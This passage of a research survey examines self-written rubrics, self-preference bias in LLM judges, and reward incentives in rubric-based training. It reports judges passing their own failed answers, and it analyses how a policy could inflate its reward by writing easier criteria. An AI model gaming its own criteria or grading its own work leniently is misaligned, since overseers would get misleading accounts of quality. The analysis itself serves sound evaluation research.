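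These figures probably overstate how much the models could have fixed if told only where their errors were. The checklists are written from reference answers, with instructions to include specific facts and intermediate conclusions, so an item can give away part of the solution. GPT-4.1 also supplies the feedback and does the final marking, so a model that revises four times gets several chances at a lenient mark. In a separate check, GPT-4.1's verdicts agreed with human ones 90% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 reaches 98.4% when given the failed items, which means that GPT-4.1 eventually accepted nearly all its answers, though some of those may still be wrong.

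The low scores without help may also depend on the set-up. Lee and colleagues note that other prompts or a higher token limit could change the results. They capped outputs at 10,000 tokens, which may be why GPT-5 reached only 79% when given the failed items, while the older GPT-4.1 reached 95.5%. Results also varied by field. On law problems, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points without help and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0.

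In another experiment, the models received feedback on only half of the checklist. They fixed most of the faults they were told about but still struggled with the others. This suggests that self-written checklists may leave many faults unfixed, since even the best prompting method on RubricBench recovered only about half of the human criteria.

### Revising with a self-written rubric

None of the RefineBench settings has the model write its own checklist. *RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, 2026) tests this on programming tasks that combine several software tools, for example to plan a trip. The same model writes the rubric and the program, grades the program and revises it, while the rubric stays fixed. The program may run only once, so the model has to find its mistakes beforehand. In one case, a draft passes "-pool" to a hotel-booking tool to exclude hotels with pools. The tool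 doesn't support this, but the program would run without an error message. The model marks the relevant rubric item as failed, and its next draft filters the results after the search.

A program succeeds if its output matches a known answer, so an easy rubric can't raise the success rate by itself. A higher success rate is therefore stronger evidence of improvement than a higher score on the checklist that guided the revision.

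| Method | Average of seven models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 62% | 74% |
| Revision after free-form self-criticism | 64% | 71% |
| Revision after running the code | 74% | 79% |
| Best of five, by the model's own rating | 62% | 75% |
| Best of five, by a rubric for the task | 69% | 76% |
| Revision with one general rubric | 78% | 83% |
| Revision with a rubric for the task | 86% | 88% |

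Revising with a rubric written for the task gave the best result on all seven models. Free-form self-criticism made five of them worse, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, so newer models have not clearly overcome the weakness that RefineBench found. Even running the code helped less than the rubric did, because many mistakes don't cause an error. GPT-4.1's success rate was almost the same when Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked its programs as when GPT-4.1 marked them itself (86% against 85%).

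The model's own criteria account for only part of the gain. Of the 24 points between one attempt and the full method, 16 came from revising with the same general rubric on every task. The prompt for writing task-specific rubrics also lists four categories of mistake that the researchers had identified, such as using the wrong arguments or inventing a value that should have come from an earlier tool. Removing the rules about which tool to choose lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score by 16 points, but didn't significantly change the score of the stronger GPT-4o. The model also has the tools' documentation, which specifies exactly what a correct call looks like. A model advising a patient or writing an essay usually has nothing comparable to check against.

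When LeVine and colleagues replaced the parameter names in the documentation with wrong ones, GPT-4o succeeded on 60% of tasks in one attempt but on only 42% after revising with a rubric. The model had copied the wrong names into its criteria and then rewritten correct code to match them. Shortening the documentation lowered all the scores, but the rubric's advantage remained. Revising with a rubric brought no clear benefit on single-step tasks, which have no connections between tools to check.

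Selection helped less than revision. A task-specific rubric improved best-of-five selection by 10 to 14 points for the four OpenAI models but did not help the two open-weight models, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3.6-27B. LeVine and colleagues' explanation is that selection requires scores accurate enough to rank the answers, while revision requires a list of things to fix and a reliable signal for when to stop. Gemma's scores were inaccurate in the middle of the range, but 87% of the programs it gave full marks worked.

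A rubric can also make selection worse. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, give an example with three equally weighted criteria, one for correctness and two for style. The right answer, "Canberra", meets only the correctness criterion, while a wrong answer meets both style criteria, so best-of-N selection would return the wrong answer.

Other tests of newer models give mixed results:

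- In *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 and two other small models revised code for ten rounds, and all three made it more efficient. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while the cost kept rising steadily.
- *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) found that adding an explicit self-criticism step improved revision in most of its reasoning tests, especially for weaker models. Single corrections were unreliable, so the method takes a majority vote over several revised answers.
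- In *CCTU* (2026), a test of tool use under many constraints, a program tells models in detail which constraints they have broken. They still fixed only some of their errors. Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at this than the others, and turning on extended reasoning helped some models but made others worse.

Newer models can therefore improve their own work in some settings, especially when the task gives them something definite to check against. The *CCTU* result suggests that the near-perfect scores models reach on RefineBench when told which checklist items they failed don't carry over to every kind of task.

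### When the checklist leaves something out

Suppose a user writes: "My flight leaves Heathrow at 10:00. Plan my morning from my hotel in central London. I don't want to get up before 7:00, and I'd like a proper breakfast." The model writes five checklist items, all taken from the request. Its draft has the user get up at 7:00, leave at 7:30 and reach the airport at 8:30, with no breakfast. The model marks the breakfast item as failed and revises the plan. In the new plan, the user eats at the hotel from 7:30 to 8:30 and reaches Heathrow at 9:30.

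| Item | Draft | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from the hotel | met | met |
| Has the user get up at 7:00 or later | met | met |
| Includes a proper breakfast | not met | met |
| Gives a time for each step | met | met |
| Reaches Heathrow before 10:00 | met | met |
| **Score** | **4 / 5** | **5 / 5** |
| *Not on the checklist: leaves time for security and boarding* | *met* | *not met* |

The revision passes every checklist item but makes the user miss the flight, which they would have caught by following the draft. A better revision would have kept the 7:30 departure and had the user eat breakfast at the airport after security. That plan also scores 5 out of 5, so the model could not have used the scores to choose between the two revisions.

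The model could have avoided this by adding an item about security or by making the last item stricter. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives examples of both flaws, a missing criterion that leaves a factual error unchecked and a vague one that lets a wrong answer pass. The prompt template in *Rubricon* (2026) can include an expert's answer for the rubric's author to read. In this case, a travel agent's timetable would have shown the model how early to arrive.

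If a model revises an answer to meet a checklist, scoring the revision with the same checklist would record an improvement. *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write criteria and revise answers to meet them. It reports that 73% of the revised answers improved, but this result is limited because GPT-5 scored both versions on the criterion that had guided the revision. Nearly 7% got worse even on that criterion.

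A model may not find such flaws by rereading its checklist. Yang and colleagues used a model to add a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from three benchmarks, then asked two models which version of each rubric was better. From the rubric text alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose correctly 72%, 40% and 38% of the time. When it compared answers written to satisfy each version, those figures rose to 84%, 91% and 73%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite improved even more. The experiment tested added criteria, not missing ones, but for the airport plan, comparing the two timetables side by side might also help a model notice that one of them misses the flight.

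## Does self-preference enter through the criteria or through the grading?

In the airport example, the model marked every checklist item correctly but still gave full marks to a plan that would make the traveller miss the flight, because the checklist left out security. If the checklist had included security, the model could still have favoured its own plan by marking that item as met when it wasn't. Either error can inflate a model's scores for its own answers, and each needs a different remedy.

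Self-preference enters through the grading when a judge passes its own answers on criteria that they fail. A different judge might fix this, but a better rubric may not. Self-preference enters through the criteria when the model writing the rubric lists what it would do itself and leaves out what it wouldn't think of. Its answers then score well even if the judge makes no mistakes, so replacing the judge would not remove the bias.

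### How a flawless judge can favour the author

Suppose a user asks how to back up a Windows laptop before sending it away for repair. Model A tends to give practical detail. It tells the user to copy the files to an external drive, names the folders to copy, and recommends a drive size. Model B tends to address what could go wrong. It also recommends an external drive, but then has the user open a few of the copied files as a test and sign out of their accounts before handing the laptop over. Each model writes a rubric of three equally weighted criteria, and a judge that never makes a mistake applies both rubrics.

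| Criterion | Whose rubric lists it | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the files to an external drive | A's and B's | met | met |
| Names the folders to copy | A's | met | not met |
| Recommends a size of drive | A's | met | not met |
| Has the user test the copies | B's | not met | met |
| Has the user sign out of accounts | B's | not met | met |
| Has the user save the disk's recovery key | neither | not met | not met |
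| **Score on A's rubric** | | **3/3** | **1/3** |
| **Score on B's rubric** | | **1/3** | **3/3** |
| **Score on all six criteria** | | **3/6** | **3/6** |

Every criterion is reasonable and every verdict is correct, yet the ranking reverses when the author changes. On the full list, the answers tie.

If the laptop's disk is encrypted, Windows may ask for the recovery key after a repair shop replaces the main circuit board, and a user without the key can't get into the disk. Neither model's answer or rubric mentions the key, so each model gives its own answer full marks. Comparing the two rubrics would reveal that the models disagree about folders and testing, but not that both omitted the key. Catching that omission takes an author who knows about the key, so a second model of equal capability is only a partial safeguard.

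The size of the bias depends on how closely an author's list matches its answers. Take the full list of things that matter, all equally important, and pick one at random. Let *L* be 1 if the author's rubric includes it and *M* be 1 if the answer meets it. If the rubric contains nothing irrelevant, then

$$P(M=1\mid L=1)=P(M=1)+\frac{\text{Cov}(L,M)}{P(L=1)}$$

The left-hand side is the score on the author's rubric, and the first term on the right is the score the answer deserves. On A's rubric, the covariance for answer A is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Dividing this by 0.5 gives 0.5, which raises the score from the deserved 0.5 to full marks. For answer B, the covariance is slightly negative, so the score falls from 0.5 to 0.33. An incomplete rubric does no harm on average if its gaps are unrelated to the gaps in the answer, but the gaps are likely to coincide when one model writes both.

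A judge that follows a rubric is unlikely to make up for what the rubric leaves out, as Chen and colleagues also note. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) found that incomplete criteria systematically distorted judges' assessments. Adding more criteria has a drawback too, because judges tended to give similar scores on every dimension even when an answer was clearly weaker on some.

### Judges that pass their own failures

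Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested the grading side directly in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They kept the criteria fixed and had 12 models grade their own and each other's answers. Two of their benchmarks have criteria that a program can check, so the correct verdicts are known. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". LiveCodeBench has programming problems with hidden tests, and they turned 5,685 of these tests into yes/no criteria. When grading, the models had to reach their verdicts by reading the answers.

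For each judge *J* and each model *G* that wrote answers, let *O(J, G)* be the share of *G*'s failed criteria that *J* wrongly marks as met. Self-preference is then the ratio

$$\frac{O(J,J)}{\text{average of }O(J,G)\text{ over models }G\text{ from other families}}$$

A generally lenient judge has a ratio of 1, because it is as lenient towards others as towards itself. The table shows five of the judges.

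| Judge | IFEval: own failures passed / others' | Ratio | LiveCodeBench: own failures passed / others' | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 98.6% / 95.8% | 1.03 | 13.9% / 9.0% | 1.54 |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.0% / 61.7% | 1.30 | 6.3% / 7.6% | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.9% / 36.6% | 0.98 | 29.7% / 16.6% | 1.78 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 24.1% / 18.5% | 1.30 | 19.9% / 3.3% | 5.97 |
| GPT-5 | 21.9% / 14.9% | 1.47 | 38.0% / 1.9% | 20.15 |

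On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges were more likely to pass a failed criterion when the answer was their own, which gives them a ratio above 1. GPT-5 was almost 50% more likely to do so, but that figure is very uncertain because GPT-5 failed only 32 criteria and passed itself on seven of them. The 95% confidence interval for its ratio runs from 0.48 to 2.53. Only Qwen3-235B and Gemma 3 27B had ratios clearly above 1. Some of the other judges could hardly have shown a bias. Gemma 3 4B, for example, passed 96% of other models' failures, so its ratio could not have exceeded about 1.04.

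The results on LiveCodeBench are much stronger. Eight judges had ratios clearly above 1, and GPT-5 passed 128 of the 337 tests that its own programs failed. One likely reason is that the judge has to work out what a program does by reading it, and a model that misunderstood something when it wrote the program may misunderstand it again when it grades.

GPT-5's mistakes might also be harder to spot than other models' mistakes, whoever grades them. Pombal and colleagues tested this by grouping the programs by how accurately all 12 judges had graded them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in most of these groups, although GPT-oss-120B's fell from 6 to between 1 and 2 in two groups. They also compared GPT-5 with one strong model at a time, using only tests that both had failed, and found ratios of 5.5, 7.1 and 12.3. Mistakes that are harder to spot therefore explain part of the factor of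 20. These controls may not remove their whole effect, since two programs can fail the same test and one failure can still be harder to spot than the other.

Other results suggest that judges respond to signs that an answer is their own. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open-weight judges to identify which outputs they had written. On LiveCodeBench, the combined ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own outputs that they recognised and 0.72 for those that they didn't. Judges showed far more self-preference when comparing two answers directly than when applying a rubric, perhaps because a judge can recognise its own answer more easily beside another answer. They showed about as much self-preference when giving one overall score as when applying a rubric.

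Turning on reasoning made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more accurate at grading IFEval (92% of verdicts were correct, up from 84%), but its self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6, so a judge can become more accurate overall while improving least on its own answers.

### Criteria that leave room for judgement

HealthBench's criteria come from physicians and can't be checked by a program, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five large judges from different families as the reference. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 scored its own answers 4.6 points out of 100 higher than the reference did, which could easily change its rank among leading models. Gemma 3 4B scored its own answers 10.9 points higher. But six of the other judges also overrated Gemma's answers by 3 to 5 points, so perhaps a third of that excess is unrelated to Gemma grading itself.

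On HealthBench, six judges were clearly more lenient towards their own answers and four, including both Llama 4 models, were clearly stricter. These figures probably understate self-preference, because the reference vote includes a model from every family. When Pombal and colleagues removed a judge's own family from the vote, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and GPT-oss-120B's from 1.00 to 1.26.

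Some kinds of criteria made self-preference worse. Pombal and colleagues estimated how much more the odds of a wrongly favourable verdict rose for a judge's own answers on each kind of criterion. The extra increase was twofold for criteria on emergency referrals and global health, and about 6.5-fold for those on communication, though the communication estimate is very imprecise (interval 1.1 to 38). Criteria that deduct marks for a fault added only 8%.

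Using several judges reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. On LiveCodeBench, a majority vote of five judges lowered GPT-5's ratio from 20 to 4 and Claude Sonnet's from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, none of the reductions was statistically clear. A majority vote can't correct errors that most of the judges share. On criteria that every model had failed, the judges agreed more than chance would predict, which means they often made the same mistakes. In a comparison of 2,497 possible panels, the judges' accuracy mattered much more than the number of model families they came from. Leaving out criteria on which judges often disagree also reduced self-preference.

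Newer models show the same tendency. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then scored all eight answers on five fixed criteria and ranked them, without knowing which model had written each one. All eight favoured themselves, and on average a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. The preference persisted without the rubric.

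This result can't be attributed entirely to grading, even though every judge had the same rubric. One criterion was "How useful is the response for providing high-quality clinical care?", which leaves the judge to decide what counts as useful. If a judge favors the kind of detail it puts in its own answers, it is in effect adding its own criteria to the rubric. A criterion like "No commas" leaves much less room for this. The judges also didn't have to base their rankings on their scores.

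### Studies that found no bias

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* found no self-preference under detailed rubrics. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and graded all the answers. On average, they gave their own family's answers about half a point less, out of 100, than the other family's. With only one model per family, the study can't separate self-preference from other differences between the two models, as the paper acknowledges. The study also used few questions, and most of the answers were good, so a biased judge had few failures to overlook.

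The rubrics may explain the difference from Pombal and colleagues' results. For 16 of the 24 questions, the exam board had published an official answer, so a judge could compare texts without solving the problem. A LiveCodeBench judge has to work out what a program would do. Self-preference seems to be smallest when a judge can check a criterion against material it has been given, and larger when it has to rely on its own reasoning or taste. If so, self-written criteria would be prone to self-preference, because they come without an official answer unless the model writes that too.

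Two further null results are weaker evidence against self-preference than they seem. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks with fixed rubrics, replaced its Claude judge with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The ranking of 13 models hardly changed, with Claude Opus 4.6 still first and DeepSeek-V3.2 still tenth. *CoEval* (2026) removed every judge that came from the same company as the model it was grading, and no ranking changed. A ranking only changes if the bias is larger than the gap between two models, so a judge in either study could give its own outputs four extra points without moving up if the next model was five points ahead.

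### How much of it is really self-preference?

Early studies often compared the scores a judge gave its own answers with the scores it gave other models' answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond the Surface* that this makes a model that writes better answers look biased. They instead compare the judge's scores with independent judgements of the same answers. Pombal and colleagues deal with the same problem by using known correct verdicts on IFEval and LiveCodeBench.

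Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, raise a further objection. A judge's wrong answers come mostly from questions that it finds hard, and on those questions it is also likely to be a poor judge. It may choose its own wrong answer over a correct one because it can't tell which is right. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured the difference

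$$\Delta=s_J(o_J,o_R)-s_J(o_K,o_R)$$

Here *s* is the probability that judge *J* votes for the first of two answers. The better answer is *o*<sub>R</sub>, the judge's own inferior answer is *o*<sub>J</sub>, and another model's inferior answer is *o*<sub>K</sub>. Only a positive difference counts as self-preference.

Across four earlier studies, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons, this control removed on average 89.6% of the self-preference measured by the original methods, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. On a reading comprehension test, for example, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own wrong answers a 30% chance of being right and other models' wrong answers 36.5%, so if anything it rated its own more strictly. Some bias remained. On general instructions, Qwen2.5-32B gave its own inferior answers 22% and other models' only about 10%.

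Roytburg and colleagues studied choices between two answers, mostly by older models, so their 90% figure doesn't transfer directly to rubrics. Pombal and colleagues' ratio also already includes a comparison with other models' failures, though those failures may be on different criteria. Their closest match to Roytburg's control is the comparison limited to criteria that both models failed. GPT-5 still favoured itself there, by a factor of at least 5 on LiveCodeBench and 1.3 to 1.5 on HealthBench. The smaller effects are less certain. When Pombal and colleagues compared each judge only with models of similar quality on HealthBench, Qwen3-235B's ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.95, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 0.90 to 1.13.

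A model grading its own work can give a wrong answer full marks because it recognised its own style or because it couldn't solve the question. The cause may not matter much to someone using the grades, but it does matter when choosing a remedy. Hiding who wrote the answer might help in the first case but can't help in the second.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the effect of writing style by having ten models choose story elements from a shared list of 200 ready-made sentences. Each model chose 20 elements, 30 times over. Each model then graded all the selections from 1 to 7 on four fixed criteria. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher scores on average. But the average self-preference was practically zero (0.003 points) after adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of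 each judge, and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

The ten models had distinct tastes. In 51% of cases, a simple classifier could tell which model had made a selection. Yet on average the models did not reward their own tastes when applying someone else's criteria. Individual judges varied a good deal, so the average may hide opposite tendencies. The experiment also doesn't show what would have happened if the models had written the criteria themselves.

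When Chae and colleagues labelled a selection as the judge's own, the judge scored it about 0.4 points higher than when they attributed it to another language model, regardless of who had made it. All ten judges showed this effect. When a model writes, grades and revises an answer in one conversation, the answer is always labelled as its own. By contrast, Ansari and colleagues found that real model names slightly weakened self-preference, so the wording of a label may matter.

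### Nearby evidence on the criteria side

Few studies bear directly on whether a model's criteria favour its own answers. For that to happen, models must write different criteria, and they do. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had five models write criteria for tasks such as summarising and conversation, then apply them. Each model applied its own criteria fairly consistently, but different models agreed much less. The answers came from existing datasets, so the study couldn't test whether a model's criteria favoured its own answers.

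*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) varied which model wrote the rubric and kept the judge the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted people's preferences between generated images with 75.9% accuracy without a rubric, 77.5% with criteria from the small Qwen3-VL-8B, 78.3% with criteria from GPT-5 and 79.2% with its own. Gemini may write slightly better criteria than GPT-5, or it may be better at applying criteria it wrote itself. Testing a second judge would have helped to distinguish these explanations. Here too, the images being judged did not come from the model that wrote the rubric.

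The closest evidence comes from models that write whole benchmarks. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) separated the writing of a test from the grading. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, and all three translated them into English. An independent translation metric scored the results in one version, and the model that wrote the texts graded the translations in another. The measure of bias is a model's rank (from 1 to 3) on its own test minus its average rank on the other two models' tests, so a negative number means that the model does better on its own test.

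| Setting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the texts, independent metric grades | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Model writes the texts and grades | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

The first row is the benchmark equivalent of criteria-side bias, since no model takes part in the grading. The bias is small but suggests that a test can favour the model that wrote it even without a biased judge. When that model also acted as judge, the bias was significantly larger for all three models. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two sources compound, though this isn't clear for every model. When the models only graded translations of human-written texts, the bias in this direction was −0.30 for Gemini, −0.44 for GPT-4.1 and −0.30 for Claude. Only Claude's combined figure is larger than its figure for grading alone, and the averages may not cover the same languages.

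Xu and colleagues trace the test-writing bias to repetitive texts. Models writing in languages they know poorly fall back on a few patterns of their own, and each translates its own patterns better than the other models do. Using only the most varied quarter of the texts reduced the bias for all three models. The bias almost disappeared when the models wrote in English, which they know well. The models also chose texts they could translate well. Translations scored better when the models wrote a text together with its translation than when they wrote the text alone.

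Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, used benchmarks that include both questions and correct answers. Seven models wrote tests in mathematics and general knowledge, and each took all of them. Scores were relative to the average model, so 1.10 means 10% above average. On their own tests, models gained an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in general knowledge compared with human-written tests. Yuan and colleagues then varied one ingredient at a time:

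| Source of the advantage | Mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer key, with human questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| The model's choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| The model's wording of human questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The effects overlap, so their sum is larger than the total effect. The answer key accounts for most of the advantage because a model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to repeat it when taking the test.

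The same applies to rubrics that contain specific facts. If the model writing the rubric has learned, wrongly, that a medicine is safe with alcohol, it may write a criterion requiring the answer to say so. Its own answer then passes and another model's correct answer fails, even if the judge applies the criterion perfectly. In the laptop example, the criteria were all sound but left things out. A false criterion does more damage because it penalises correct answers.

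The effects of wording probably don't carry over from benchmarks to rubrics. Familiar wording can help the policy with a benchmark question because the policy has to read it, but in most rubric methods the policy never sees the criteria before it answers. Choosing benchmark questions is only partly comparable to choosing criteria, because a rubric's author usually has to accept the user's prompt and can choose only which aspects of the answer to check.

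Omission matters more for rubrics than for these benchmarks. A mathematics question with one correct answer tests the whole solution, but a rubric for medical advice can leave out the most important warning. The small effect of question choice in Yuan and colleagues' study is therefore no reason to expect a small effect from the choice of criteria. Xu and colleagues found the largest bias where the models were weakest, which suggests looking for an effect on subjects a model knows little about, such as a rare disease. A model is more likely to leave the same gap in its rubric and its answer on those subjects.

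### An experiment that would separate the two

To measure both effects at once, researchers would have every model act as author, judge and policy in every combination. Let *S* be the average score when author *a* writes the rubrics, judge *j* applies them and policy *p* writes the answers. Then

$$S_{ajp}=Q_p+\alpha_a+\beta_j+\gamma[a=p]+\delta[j=p]+\varepsilon[a=j]+\zeta[a=j=p]$$

where each square bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. *Q* is the policy's real quality, which experts or a program would have to establish. The terms *α* and *β* allow for easy rubrics and lenient judges. Criteria-side self-preference is *γ*, and grading-side self-preference is *δ*. The term *ε* covers any effect of a judge applying its own criteria, as may have happened with Gemini, and *ζ* shows whether the effects compound when one model does everything.

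The experiment would also need rubrics from human experts. If all the models left out the recovery key, none of their rubrics would favour its author on that point, and *γ* would not reflect the omission. Instead, outputs would score too high on every model's rubrics compared with the experts'.

With four models and 500 prompts, this comes to 32,000 gradings of a full answer, which is affordable. The expensive part is having experts write 500 rubrics and assess 2,000 answers. No published study appears to have run the whole design. The closest ones each cover part of it:

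| Study | Author | Judge | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pombal and colleagues | People (fixed criteria) | 12 models | The same 12 models |
| Siro and colleagues | Five models | The same five models | Existing answers |
| *Auto-Rubric as Reward* | Three models | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Existing images |
| Xu and colleagues | Three models, writing test texts instead of criteria | The test's author, or an independent metric | The same three models |

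Programming tasks offer an easier way to measure self-preference in the criteria alone, because a unit test is a criterion that a computer can apply without error. Each model could write a program and a set of tests for every problem, and researchers could run every program on every model's tests. They could then use the benchmark's own hidden tests to identify the faulty programs. If faulty programs passed their own author's tests more often than other models' tests of similar strictness, the bias could only have come from the criteria.

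## What happens when a policy is rewarded for meeting criteria it has just written?

The models in the self-preference experiments kept the same weights throughout, so a high score for their own answers had no effect on the criteria they wrote next. In training, the scores do affect later criteria. A policy rewarded for meeting its own criteria can raise its score by writing better answers or easier criteria, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

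### Ease and information

Let *p* be the probability that the policy's answer meets a given criterion. The criterion earns 1 point if the answer meets it and 0 if not, so its expected reward is *p*. Its power to separate answers depends on the variance of that result:

$$\text{Var}(c)=p(1-p)$$

The probability that two randomly sampled answers get different verdicts is twice this number. Both are highest when *p* is 0.5 and shrink to zero as *p* approaches 1.

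Suppose a user wants a dinner recipe for six people that takes less than an hour, and mentions that one guest is allergic to nuts. The policy writes five equally weighted criteria, and its own recipes meet them at these rates:

| Criterion | Expected reward, *p* | *p*(1 − *p*) | Chance that eight answers all get the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a recipe for a dinner dish | 0.99 | 0.01 | 92% |
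| Lists a quantity for every ingredient | 0.90 | 0.09 | 43% |
| Makes enough for six people | 0.70 | 0.21 | 6% |
| Takes less than an hour, with preparation | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1% |
| Warns the user to check bought sauces for nuts | 0.20 | 0.16 | 17% |

The expected score on this rubric is the average of the *p* column, 0.66. If the policy replaced the last two criteria with "uses clear English" and "answers the request", each with a *p* of 0.99, the expected score would rise to 0.91 without any change in the recipes. The sum of the *p*(1 − *p*) column would fall from 0.72 to 0.33, and the rubric would no longer cover the sauces, which matter most to the allergic guest. If all five criteria had a *p* of 0.99 and the verdicts were independent, all eight answers in a group would get full marks about two-thirds of the time, and in those cases the policy would learn nothing from the prompt.

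Reward and information conflict only when *p*, the share of answers that meet a criterion, is above 0.5. Any change that makes the criterion easier then raises the reward and lowers the information. If only 20% of answers meet the criterion, a slightly easier version increases both.

Educational testing has the same trade-off, since a question that every student answers correctly doesn't separate stronger students from weaker ones. Item response theory, the statistical method behind adaptive exams, models the chance of a correct answer, *p*, from a student's ability and a question's difficulty. As *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) explains, a question is most informative when *p* is 0.5 and almost uninformative when *p* is near 0 or 1. In the standard logistic model, the information is *a*²*p*(1 − *p*), where *a* is the question's discrimination, or how sharply *p* rises with ability.

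*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) applies a close variant of this model to rubrics, with criteria as the questions and answer quality as the ability. The factor *a* matters because a *p* of 0.5 doesn't guarantee a useful criterion. "Takes less than an hour" and "uses the word delicious" might both have a *p* of 0.5, but only one of them has much to do with quality. *p* only sets an upper limit on how well a criterion can separate good answers from bad ones. Suppose half of all answers are good and half are bad. If 99% of answers meet a criterion, good answers can meet it at most 2 percentage points more often than bad ones. If 50% meet it, the difference can be up to 100 points.

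A criterion's weight doesn't correct for this because, as Yazdani and colleagues point out, it reflects how much the criterion should count, not how well it separates the current answers. When they estimated the information in each criterion from the judge's verdicts, they could leave 21% of criteria unjudged and still get advantages that correlated at 0.95 with those from the full rubric. An easy criterion may still be worth keeping. If none of the policy's recipes contains nuts, "contains no nuts" doesn't separate them, but it would penalise a later version of the policy that began to add nuts.

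### When the reward reaches the rubric

Whether training encourages easy criteria depends on which outputs the algorithm compares and which words it reinforces. As a rough approximation, let *q* be the score an answer would get on a common rubric, and *e* the extra score it gets because its own rubric is easier. After the algorithm subtracts the group's average, output *i* has

$$r_i-\bar r=(q_i-\bar q)+(e_i-\bar e)$$

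The incentive is direct when each output contains its own rubric and the score trains the whole output. The log-probability of such an output has two parts:

$$\log\pi(\text{rubric},\text{answer}\mid x)=\log\pi(\text{rubric}\mid x)+\log\pi(\text{answer}\mid x,\text{rubric})$$

The update multiplies both parts by the same advantage, so it reinforces the rubric's words along with the answer's. Suppose that the policy samples four outputs, and that the best answer comes with a demanding rubric and the worst with an easy one:

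| Output | Score on a common rubric | Advantage | Score on its own rubric | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer, demanding rubric | 0.8 | +1.41 | 0.6 | −1.41 |
| Average answer, average rubric | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Average answer, average rubric | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Worst answer, easy rubric | 0.4 | −1.41 | 1.0 | +1.41 |

With separate rubrics, the update makes the worst answer more likely and the best one less likely. It also makes the policy more likely to write easy rubrics.

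The incentive is absent when all the answers in a group share one rubric and the update trains only the answers. The *e* terms are then equal and cancel out, and the update doesn't reinforce any of the rubric's words. Li and colleagues always train the policy this way, with a rubric writer that stays fixed for 50 steps and supplies one rubric per question. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does the same, with 64 rubrics for 512 answers in each policy update.

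Criteria can be too easy even without this incentive. Chen, Jiang and colleagues examined 32,653 groups of eight answers from their training run. In 75% of the groups, every answer scored at least 0.8. In 24.5%, all eight scores were identical, and 95.5% of those ties were at 0.8 or above. The rubrics were this easy even though separate training phases rewarded the rubric writer for telling answers apart. The share of groups in which every answer scored at least 0.8 was 74% near step 50 and 76% by step 700, so most of the ease was present early in training. The high scores may also come partly from a lenient judge, since a model with only 1.7 billion parameters gave them. To show that a policy has learned to write easy criteria, a researcher therefore has to compare the criteria at the end of training with those at the start.

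The incentive to write easier rubrics is indirect when the two roles share weights but the score trains only the answers. An update that improves the answers also changes how the model writes rubrics, but the reward doesn't favour easier ones. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) train one model both to solve mathematics problems and to write criteria for the reasoning. They calculate a separate reward and advantage for each role, so a high grade for a solution doesn't increase the reward for writing the rubric.

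In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model that splits a task into subtasks and hands each one to a copy of itself, along with a rubric that the model later uses to grade the copy's work. They argue that if the reward for the task also trained the rubric writing, the two abilities would adapt to each other, and rubric scores would rise without any improvement in the work. They therefore keep the rewards separate, and leave the rubric's words out of the updates that train the model to solve subtasks. The model also has to write the rubric before the copy starts, so it can't tailor the criteria to a finished attempt, though it could still write criteria that any attempt is likely to meet.

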